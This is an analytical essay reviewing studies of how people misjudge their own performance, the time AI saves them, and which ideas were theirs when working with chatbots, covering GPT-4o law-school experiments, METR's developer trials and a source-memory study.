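Participants thought they had scored 1.2 problems lower than GPT-4o would have alone, but they had actually scored 0.7 lower. They were roughly right about how they compared with GPT-4o but wrong about how well it would have done. If they had known its real score and made the same comparison, they would have estimated their own score at about 12.4, which is slightly too low.

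The way people used GPT-4o fits this account. They sent it an average of 2.4 messages per problem, and about three quarters of all messages mostly repeated the problem's text. When asked how they had used it, 59% said, in effect, that they pasted in the problem and trusted the reply. Estimating their own score was therefore much the same as estimating GPT-4o's.

The split is only arithmetic, though, so it can't show which belief came first. Someone who felt she had done well might have concluded that GPT-4o must be good. Some participants must also have given impossible answers above 20 for GPT-4o's score, because the answers vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 with that average could. This probably didn't distort the result much. The researchers divided participants into four groups by score, and two of those groups show no sign of the problem and had average answers of 17.7 and 18.0.

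About 22% of participants said they had used GPT-4o only to check answers they had worked out themselves. They scored just 10.5 on average and overestimated their score by 5.5, more than any other group. Overrating GPT-4o doesn't easily explain this, since they relied on it least. But this is weak evidence at most, because the researchers grouped participants by their own descriptions of what they did, and the group averages are not quite consistent with the overall averages.

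### The same error without AI

The second experiment had 452 participants, of whom 245 used GPT-4o and 207 worked alone. This time the researchers promised a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first experiment had not bothered to think about how well they were doing.

| | With GPT-4o | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
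| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers, from 0 to 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, from 0 to 100 | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o users scored 3.6 problems higher than people who worked alone, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 problems higher, so both groups overestimated by about the same amount. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.7 problems for the difference in overestimation. In both groups, confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC.

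People who used AI overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, but so did people who worked without it. These results do not support the popular view that AI made people more overconfident. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that AI "causes users to significantly overestimate their abilities", and the headline of an Aalto University press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, makes a similar claim.

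The first experiment gives the popular reading more support, but it had no comparison group of its own. Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for an earlier study, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). In their statistical model, the bias of GPT-4o users was about twice that of the earlier sample (0.45 against 0.23). In the second experiment, the bias was 0.63 with GPT-4o and 0.75 without, which is not a clear difference. The researchers attribute the discrepancy between the experiments to the second one's smaller sample. But the second comparison is also fairer, because the team recruited both groups for the same study and offered them the same bonus.

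The study still has a weakness. The researchers started with 250 people in each group and excluded 43 of those who worked alone, but only five of those who used GPT-4o. Most were excluded for finishing too quickly. Careless people were probably easier to spot when they worked alone, because sending messages to GPT-4o slowed the others down. If careless people judge themselves unusually badly or well, removing them mainly from one group would have affected the comparison.

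The statistical model, which accounts for the maximum score of 20, also showed no clear difference in bias between the groups. The maximum matters when comparing raw scores because GPT-4o users had less room to overestimate. They averaged 13.3, so they could overestimate by at most 6.7 problems on average, and they overestimated by 57% of that amount. People without AI could overestimate by up to 10.3 problems and overestimated by 38% of that amount.

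In other experiments with an unaided comparison group, AI help did not consistently increase overconfidence. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who also handed over the work of remembering became underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. People underestimated their test scores whether or not they had practised with AI, and the size of the error did not differ significantly.

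### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, disappeared when people used AI. In one test of logical reasoning in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the lowest-scoring quarter of participants did better than only about 12% of the group, but on average they believed they had done better than 68%. The top quarter somewhat underestimated themselves.

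Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people do badly and also can't tell that they have done badly. Spotting a flaw in an argument, for example, takes much the same skill as avoiding one.

Critics reply that the pattern would appear even if everyone judged themselves equally well, partly because luck affects scores, which leads to regression to the mean. Suppose two students usually get 10 out of 20, and both guess they got 12. One has a bad day and scores 7, while the other has a good day and scores 13. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the "weak" student overestimated by five and the "strong" one underestimated by one, although they are equally skilled and made the same guess.

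Besides luck, the pattern could come from people having only a vague idea of how they did and falling back on an optimistic default. If everyone guesses 13, a person who scored 6 is off by 7 and a person who scored 13 is exactly right, but neither has more insight. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call this the noise-plus-bias account.

They tested it against the dual burden with 151 students and graduates, who solved puzzles about patterns of shapes. To keep luck out of the comparison, they measured skill with one set of 48 puzzles and self-judgment with a separate set of 90. Weaker participants' confidence was less informative about which answers were right, but only by as much as their weaker performance would predict. They were also less confident than stronger participants. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in people's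 scores rather than in how well they judged themselves.

The limits of the scale can produce the pattern too. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, asked 665 economics students halfway through a statistics exam to predict their grade, and offered a bonus point for a close prediction. On average the students slightly underestimated themselves, so general overconfidence can't explain why the weakest still predicted too high. A student who deserves 95 out of 100 has far more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a student who deserves 5. A model with only random errors and limits at each end of the scale closely reproduced the students' predictions.

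A good fit doesn't rule out a psychological cause, since other models may fit as well. Jansen and colleagues found that the effect could come either from people's prior beliefs about themselves or from low performers responding less to evidence about how they are doing. Their data favoured a role for the second, which is close to what Kruger and Dunning proposed. Researchers broadly agree that the pattern exists, but not that it reveals a special lack of insight among the unskilled. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* questions whether the pattern itself exists in creativity.

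### What "disappears" means

To separate these explanations, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about each unknown quantity and updates them with the data. It describes a participant's actual and estimated scores with two formulas:

chance of getting a problem right = Φ(θ)

chance of believing one got it right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. Each person has her own skill, θ, but everyone in a group has the same bias, b, and noise, σ. A positive b means that people estimate their scores as if they were more skilled than they are. If σ is 1, this bias is the only distortion. If σ is above 1, it also pulls all estimates towards 10 out of 20, as roughly happens on average when people are unsure how they did. The highest estimates drop the most, so strong performers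 overestimate by much less than weak ones.

The researchers count the Dunning–Kruger effect as present if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. By this criterion, the effect disappeared with AI. In the second experiment, σ was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with GPT-4o (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36), so with GPT-4o it could well have been 1. In the first experiment, σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for GPT-4o users.

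Putting the second experiment's values into the formulas shows what this means for people of different skill.

| Score expected from skill | Estimate with GPT-4o | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.7 (+4.7) | 11.2 (+5.2) |
| 10 | 14.2 (+4.2) | 13.8 (+3.8) |
| 14 | 16.9 (+2.9) | 16.0 (+2.0) |
| 16 | 18.1 (+2.1) | 17.0 (+1.0) |

Weak performers overestimate more than strong ones in both columns. The contrast is smaller with GPT-4o, but it would remain even if σ were exactly 1, because strong performers are closer to the maximum of 20. The raw results look similar. In the first experiment, GPT-4o users in the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and those in the highest-scoring group by 1.7. So "the effect disappears" means that the model can explain the pattern without noise, even though weak performers still overestimated more.

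This also doesn't mean that people with AI were better at judging their own performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was weak both with GPT-4o (0.34) and without it (0.25).

The narrow spread of assisted scores may explain much of the change, because it is hard to find a difference between skilled and unskilled people when almost everyone performs alike. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. The three upper groups were therefore one problem apart, and a single lucky guess could move someone from one group to the next.

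Going by the published correlations in the second experiment, the overestimate shrank by about 0.56 problems for every extra problem a GPT-4o user got right, compared with 0.71 for people without AI. These rates are fairly similar, so the gap in overestimation between the worst and best performers was narrower with GPT-4o partly because users' scores were closer together.

The model also treats θ as the participant's own skill and each answer as independent of the others. Neither assumption suits someone who copies GPT-4o's answers, since her score reflects GPT-4o's skill and she makes the same mistakes as others who copy. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled without removing whatever causes the effect. Researchers could test whether bunched scores alone can bring σ down to 1 by fitting the model to simulated people who all judge themselves in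 the same way but whose scores are bunched like these. A better experiment would give people AI systems of very different accuracy, so that assisted scores varied as much as unaided ones.

### Self-rated AI literacy

In an Aalto University press release, the psychologist Robin Welsch, who worked on the experiments, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence for this is weak. After solving the problems, GPT-4o users filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores by more, with correlations of only 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

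A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. In the first experiment, people who rated their technical understanding one point higher overestimated their scores by about half a problem more. The questionnaire's other two parts, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, were even more weakly correlated with the size of the error, and only one of those four correlations was statistically significant.

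The questionnaire also relies on what people say they know about AI. People who generally think well of themselves will tend to rate both their knowledge of AI and their score highly, even if neither rating affects the other. Because participants filled in the questionnaire last, those who believed they had done well with GPT-4o may have felt more expert as a result. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to people who worked without AI, so they can't tell whether self-described experts would have overestimated themselves just as much without it. Testing both groups' actual knowledge of AI before the task would resolve most of these doubts.

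### If the AI were nearly always right

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on GPT-4o, which got only 68% of the problems right. For someone who copies every answer:

overestimate = estimated score − 20 × the AI's accuracy

A GPT-4o user who copied every answer and estimated her score at 17.1, as in the second experiment, would overestimate it by about 3.5 problems. The same estimate would be accurate if the AI got 86% of the problems right. If the AI did better than that, she would underestimate her score and seem modest, even though she had learned nothing about herself or AI.

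With a current model, an estimate of 17 out of 20 may already be too low for these problems, but someone would have to run the same 20 problems through one to find out. The researchers note that the problems may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would affect how well its score applies to new problems.

People's estimates of how many problems they solved seem to respond only weakly to how accurate the AI is. In the later experiment on visible reasoning, by some of the same researchers, the AI got only half of the problems right, yet people who saw just its answers thought they had solved 79%. In the two experiments with GPT-4o, people thought they had solved 83% and 86%. The comparison is loose because the problems and the models differed. If estimates do rise as AI improves, overestimation could persist longer than the formula suggests.

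In a small study that points the same way, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave four maths problems of increasing difficulty to students and staff at a German institute, nearly all of whom used AI daily. The share of right answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, people's belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points. The final round had only 23 people and no comparison group, so the study can't show that AI caused the gap, but it illustrates how overestimation can grow when confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy.

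The finding most likely to hold as models improve is therefore that people don't adjust their estimates enough, rather than that they overestimate by four problems. Someone who always expects to get about 17 out of 20 will overestimate her score on hard problems and underestimate it on easy ones, whichever model she uses.

### Expecting help from an AI

Much of the error existed before participants had seen any answers from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, they expected to solve 15.96 of the 20 problems with its help, 3.0 more than they went on to solve. After they had worked through all 20, their overestimate was only half a problem larger. The fluency of GPT-4o's answers therefore can't have caused the initial overestimate.

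In some experiments, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them, although the system gives no real help. Fernandes and colleagues cite three such studies, by Kosch and colleagues (2023), Villa and colleagues (2023) and Kloft and colleagues (2024), in which expectation alone made people think they would do better or had done better. Researchers call this a placebo effect, after the improvement some patients report when they take a pill with no active ingredient.

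The placebo effect seems hard to remove by lowering people's expectations. Kloft and colleagues found that it persisted even when they described the AI negatively. It can also change people's behavior. In the study by Villa and colleagues, participants took more risks when they expected a boost to their thinking. Several researchers worked on more than one of these studies, and some also worked on the law-school experiments, so replications by other laboratories would be valuable.

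These results show that expectation can raise self-estimates, but not how much of the error in the law-school experiments it caused. People without AI also overestimated their scores, even though they expected no help. Researchers could test the role of expectation by telling half of the participants beforehand that GPT-4o gets about 14 of the 20 problems right. If their estimates fell by three or four problems, wrong beliefs about GPT-4o would explain most of the error, but if the estimates hardly changed, a general tendency to guess high would be the better explanation.

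### Koch's decoupling model

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI separates four things that normally go together: the quality of what people produce, how well they understand it, how well their confidence matches their competence, and how good they think they are. For example, an essay that a beginner writes without AI usually reads like a beginner's, which tells her something about her ability. She can lose that information when AI helps her produce an expert-looking essay. Koch rejects the common idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect, because that idea covers only how good people are and how good they think they are.

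Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and defines it by three conditions: output improves much more than understanding, people's view of themselves improves with the output, and calibration gets worse or fails to improve. The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new data, but the second law-school experiment allows a partial check of the idea.

| Quantity in Koch's model | GPT-4o users compared with people without AI |
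|---|---|
| Output | 3.6 more problems solved |
| Understanding | Not measured |
| Self-assessment | Estimate 3.5 problems higher |
| Calibration | Overestimate 0.1 smaller, AUC 0.01 higher |

Decoupling in Koch's sense would require people to think better of their own ability because the AI's output was good. These results resemble it, since self-assessment rose almost exactly in step with output and self-judgment did not improve. But the researchers asked people how many problems they had solved *using the AI*, and someone whose assisted score is 3.6 problems higher should give a higher estimate. In the first experiment, participants' estimates of what they would score without AI were 11.6 both before and after the session.

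Koch also cites the law-school experiments in support of a diagram of the model, which shows the gap between estimated and actual performance widening with AI. The second experiment contradicts this, because the gap was the same size without AI. The maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports the model better, because the students' exam scores fell but their view of their own learning did not.

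The model also predicts that the people least affected should be those with some independent evidence of their competence, such as expertise in the subject or feedback from others, because they should rely less on the quality of the output when they judge themselves. The finding about AI literacy doesn't test this, because knowing how a language model works isn't evidence of being good at logic. A proper test would compare experts with beginners and measure all four quantities in the same people, including how well they do when they no longer have the AI.

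## Misjudging the time and effort AI saves

In the law-school experiments, people expected high scores with GPT-4o before they had seen any of its answers. People also expect AI to make them faster, and that belief is harder to check, because the time saved is a difference between two durations:

time saved = time without AI − time with AI

Someone who does a task with AI can see how long it took but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't give a fair comparison, because they would be faster the second time. Researchers therefore choose at random which people or tasks get AI, then compare the average times with and without it.

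### Short tasks with a chatbot

Yu and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. They wrote 24 tasks in pairs, one easy and one harder, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and adding two numbers or seven. People could do any of them alone in under five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat box on the same page.

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot, which they did on 47% of tasks. People in a separate sample, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for easy tasks, with 38% actual use and 20% preferring AI. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of the people who got that task used the chatbot for it.

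Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but neither group in the study estimated its use. One group stated a preference, and the other made a choice with a chatbot directly below the answer box. Someone can prefer to work alone, ask the chatbot anyway, and know that she is doing so. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, even if the person only wanted to check an answer. The gap between the groups shows that stated preferences poorly predict what people do when AI is readily available, which is a weaker claim about self-knowledge.

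The second study tested beliefs more directly. Six hundred people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how much time and effort each would take, alone and with help. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on a standard workload questionnaire.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
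| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues define two illusions. Let t be the average time a task takes and E the average effort, with H for people working alone, A for people using AI, and a hat for a prediction:

speedup illusion: t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

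offloading illusion: Ê_H − Ê_A > E_H − E_A

Both definitions compare expected savings with actual savings, so people can be under an illusion even when AI helps. For example, AI did save people effort, but only about two thirds as much as they expected. It saved only 13% of the time they expected it to save, and that saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance.

The two errors have different origins. The error about a saving is the amount by which people overestimate the cost of working alone plus the amount by which they underestimate the cost of working with AI:

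time: 48.2 = 5.3 + 42.9

effort: 0.28 = 0.30 − 0.02

People knew roughly how long the task would take them alone, but they expected working with AI to take only half the time it actually took. They correctly predicted how much effort the task would take with AI, but overestimated how much it would take without it.

The optimism about time was specific to AI. Predictors who instead imagined getting help from another, highly intelligent participant expected to save only about 11 seconds.

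People spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds reading and using the reply. These add up to the total time, so the wait for GPT-4o's reply was either very short or included in one of the two figures. People who pasted in the task's text took 66 seconds, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompts. Both groups took longer than the 43 seconds that people had predicted.

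On the easy tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower (70.2 seconds against 60.2). The effect varied a lot by task. AI saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 31 seconds on adding seven numbers, but naming one Olympic medallist took 31 seconds longer with it. Everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even to add 27 and 56, so the 10-second delay reflects compulsory use. People who are free to choose could avoid much of that delay, though the first study suggests that many don't.

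These averages can't show whether everyone was moderately optimistic, or whether half were accurate and the other half expected an instant answer. Although 307 people took part in both samples, the researchers did not compare each person's predictions with their own times.

### Feedback loop or inertia

Experience with AI may not correct these beliefs. In Yu and colleagues' third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had worked alone used AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference arose because starting with AI raised the rate, not because working alone lowered it.

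People who had started with AI also agreed less with the statement that the tasks were faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate the time it saves, which leads them to use it more.

The experiment supports parts of this loop but doesn't establish all of it. Random assignment shows that using AI led to more use in the next few minutes. But the researchers asked about speed only after the last task, and by then people who had started with AI had also used it more often on the final tasks. Some may have believed that AI was faster because they had just chosen it. People who thought AI was faster did use it more, but this correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the use.

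Inertia would explain the extra use without any change in belief. One participant wrote, "I used AI because it was there", and another said that they were already using the chatbot. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia may be responsible, and point out that it could have the same effect in everyday life. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Telling people how long their first two tasks had taken, with and without AI, should reduce later use if a false belief drives it, but make little difference if habit does. A day's gap between the two phases would also help distinguish the explanations, since such inertia should fade.

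After doing the easy tasks in the third study, participants generally agreed, correctly, that working alone was faster. In the second study, by contrast, people who had only read about such tasks predicted that AI would save time on them. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but people may learn more from a little practice than the idea of a feedback loop suggests.

### Experienced developers in 2025

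METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to test how well professional programmers judge their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers and 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features, and took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use it.

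| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts correlated well with how long tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But the developers misjudged the difference AI made, and months of using it barely changed their minds. In Contractor and Reyes's learning experiment, by contrast, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately.

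The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79% after allowing for how much results usually vary between trials. But even if AI slowed the developers down by 2%, they were far off when they believed it had saved them 20%.

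The developers also chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one of them describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the work on which AI helped most. Memories of that work could also have influenced what developers said about AI at the end.

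Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the projects, with over a million lines of code on average, were hard for the models of the time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. These reasons apply much less to a small new project, or to a programmer working in unfamiliar code.

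People can also underestimate the time AI saves. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated their gain at about 35%. That is not far from the 20% gain estimated by the developers in the other trial, who were actually slower with AI. Two trials can only suggest a pattern, but this one resembles the finding about test scores, where people's estimates changed much less than their actual scores did.

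### What newer tools have changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out a whole task alone. METR (2026) reports that ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall, which suggests that developers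 could partly tell where AI would help.

AI has improved a great deal since then. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. Outside programming, *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 employees of an industrial company worked more efficiently with AI on all three types of task tested, although the quality of their work fell when the task was to acquire knowledge.

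The 2025 slowdown is now a historical result about early tools and people who knew their code unusually well. It is less clear whether the misjudgment has lasted. According to METR (2026), as far as its researchers knew, the 2025 trial was the only study to compare the results of a field experiment with participants' own estimates of the gain.

Surveys record only what people believe about AI's effect on their work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and may have been correcting, or overcorrecting, for the error their colleagues had found. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of at least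 tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

Estimates of how much AI increases speed and value can differ and both be accurate, as METR (2026) explains. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. She produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, she produces 4 of each in the same day. That output would have taken 24 hours without AI (4 for the documents and 20 for the code changes), so she can truthfully say that she works three times as fast.

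But she would never have spent 20 hours on those four code changes, because they weren't worth it. If the value of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it has risen from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 to √(4 × 4) = 4, or 2.2 times. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.7 times. METR argues that, for people who allocate their time well, the gain in value lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones. So an engineer who measures every task correctly can still overestimate how much AI has helped her if she counts all the time her new tasks would once have taken.

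### Why time is hard to judge

The developers in the 2025 trial had no good way to discover their error. They knew how long each task had taken, since the measured times were mostly their own records, which closely matched the screen recordings. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The researchers needed all 246 tasks to get an interval from 2% to 39% more time with AI. For one developer, with a sixteenth of the data, a rough calculation gives an interval from about a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. Even with perfect records, a developer couldn't have told whether AI was helping, so it is understandable that they kept to their original forecast.

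This explains why the belief persisted but not why it was optimistic to begin with. Yu and colleagues suggest that people predict too short a time because they lack a vivid picture of doing a task with AI. Someone might picture the answer appearing but leave out writing the question and reading the reply, which took up nearly all the time in their study. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the time for each step separately. If the total came out closer to 86 seconds than to 43, forgotten steps would explain much of the error. For effort, Yu and colleagues suggest that people expect unaided work to be harder than it turns out to be. No one has directly tested either explanation.

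While working with AI, people may mistake ease for speed. How long a task seems to take depends partly on how pleasant and demanding it is, and solving a problem oneself is usually more demanding than prompting or reading. In screen recordings from the 2025 trial, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, reviewing and waiting. One developer said that the work "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor, which makes sense if they valued the ease regardless of Cursor's effect on their speed.

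People can like an AI tool without believing it saves them much time. In a survey of 2,898 engineers described in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34.

It is unclear how waiting for AI affects people's sense of how long a task took. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) recounts decades of research linking computer delays to frustration and anxiety, which should make AI feel slow. But developers in the 2025 trial spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it, and one passed that time on Twitter, which may not have felt like part of the task. Agents have made time harder to judge. Developers in METR's second experiment often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent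 runs for an hour and its user then spends five minutes checking the result, the task took five minutes of her attention but just over an hour by the clock. Either could be the right figure to compare with the time she would have taken alone.

Some of the time and effort that AI adds also falls outside the task people have in mind. In a survey of developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% thought they spent less time on their work overall, but reviewing was the only activity where the average answer didn't indicate a saving. Engineers surveyed for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) most often blamed lost time on wrong or poor output, and 18% of those who described lost time mentioned checking the output. The survey's question about hours saved left out the time people spent on their colleagues' AI-generated material. Among those who used agents,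 51% reported a lower mental load and 31% a higher one.

Other drawbacks of using AI appear later. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use came with learning support. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, the failure rate was 77% in the first group and 39% in the second. Anyone who estimated the time saved as soon as the software was finished would have missed this difference.

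## Forgetting who produced what

The developers in METR's 2025 trial could look up how long a task had taken them, but most people don't record which ideas in a document were their own and which came from a chatbot, so they have to rely on memory if asked later. Source memory, which is memory for where an idea or text came from, can fail even when people remember the content well. For example, people sometimes tell a joke to the person they heard it from.

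### How people work out where a memory came from

The main theory of these errors is the source monitoring framework, which the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* explains that people infer a memory's source from what it contains, because memories are not usually labelled with their source. They often do this quickly, and tend to check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. People use cues in a similar way to judge how well they know something.

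According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of one's own thoughts typically contain less perceptual detail and more traces of mental work than memories of things seen or heard. Working with a chatbot could weaken each of the cues that people use:

- Perceptual detail: a colleague's suggestion comes with a face and a voice. A chatbot's suggestion is text on a screen, and once the user has pasted it into her document, it looks just like the text she typed.
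- Context: a colleague might have made her suggestion at Tuesday's meeting. The chatbot's ideas and the user's own came minutes apart at the same desk.
- Traces of effort: the user writes prompts, picks from the replies and rewords them, so she remembers working on an idea that she didn't come up with. If the chatbot writes up an idea of hers, she has less work to remember.

People also work out where an idea came from by considering which source is most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. A chatbot answers the user's own questions, so many of its suggestions are ones the user could plausibly have thought of.

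Psychologists first measured such errors in groups of people, and call them unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. The Marginalian (2014) recounts a 1989 experiment in which Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four students take turns naming examples of a category, then asked each student to recall only her own. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9% of cases. The rate was substantially higher in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), where people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. But the task was also different, so the computer may not be the reason for the higher rate.

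People are especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark, in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, describe earlier experiments in which people who improved an idea later claimed it far more often than people who had only imagined it or heard it again. One explanation is that improving an idea resembles coming up with it, so people later confuse the two. Perfect and Stark tested another explanation, that improving an idea makes it more personally relevant, and concluded that relevance wasn't the reason. In a 2007 study by Stark and colleagues, summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, people still claimed the ideas they had improved when the researchers asked them directly where the ideas came from. Someone who expands a chatbot's suggestion into a paragraph does much the same thing as these participants.

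People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to a partner, which vanity doesn't easily explain. Often they don't pay attention to who said what. In a simulated meeting in *Social inattentional blindness to idea stealing in meetings*, 99% of participants identified the correct solution to the problem, but only 30% noticed one person stealing another's idea.

### A memory test after a week

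Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember what they produced themselves and what a chatbot produced. Each of 184 people in the US and the UK wrote down five ideas, of one to three words each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and with GPT-4.1-mini on the rest. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. When they used it, they had to paste in its text and could only delete from it, so the wording was almost entirely the chatbot's.

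About a week later, the researchers showed participants the 40 sentences, without the original ideas, mixed with 20 they had never seen. When participants said they remembered working on a sentence, the researchers asked them whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten participants had guessed that the study was about memory.

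AI use made people somewhat less likely to recognise their work at all. They recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those for which they had used AI at both stages. AI use had larger effects on source memory. The "said the idea was theirs" column below can be calculated from the accuracy figures, because people had only two answers to choose from.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Said the idea was theirs | Right about the sentence's source |
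|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 92% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 62% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 64% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 21% | 89.2% |

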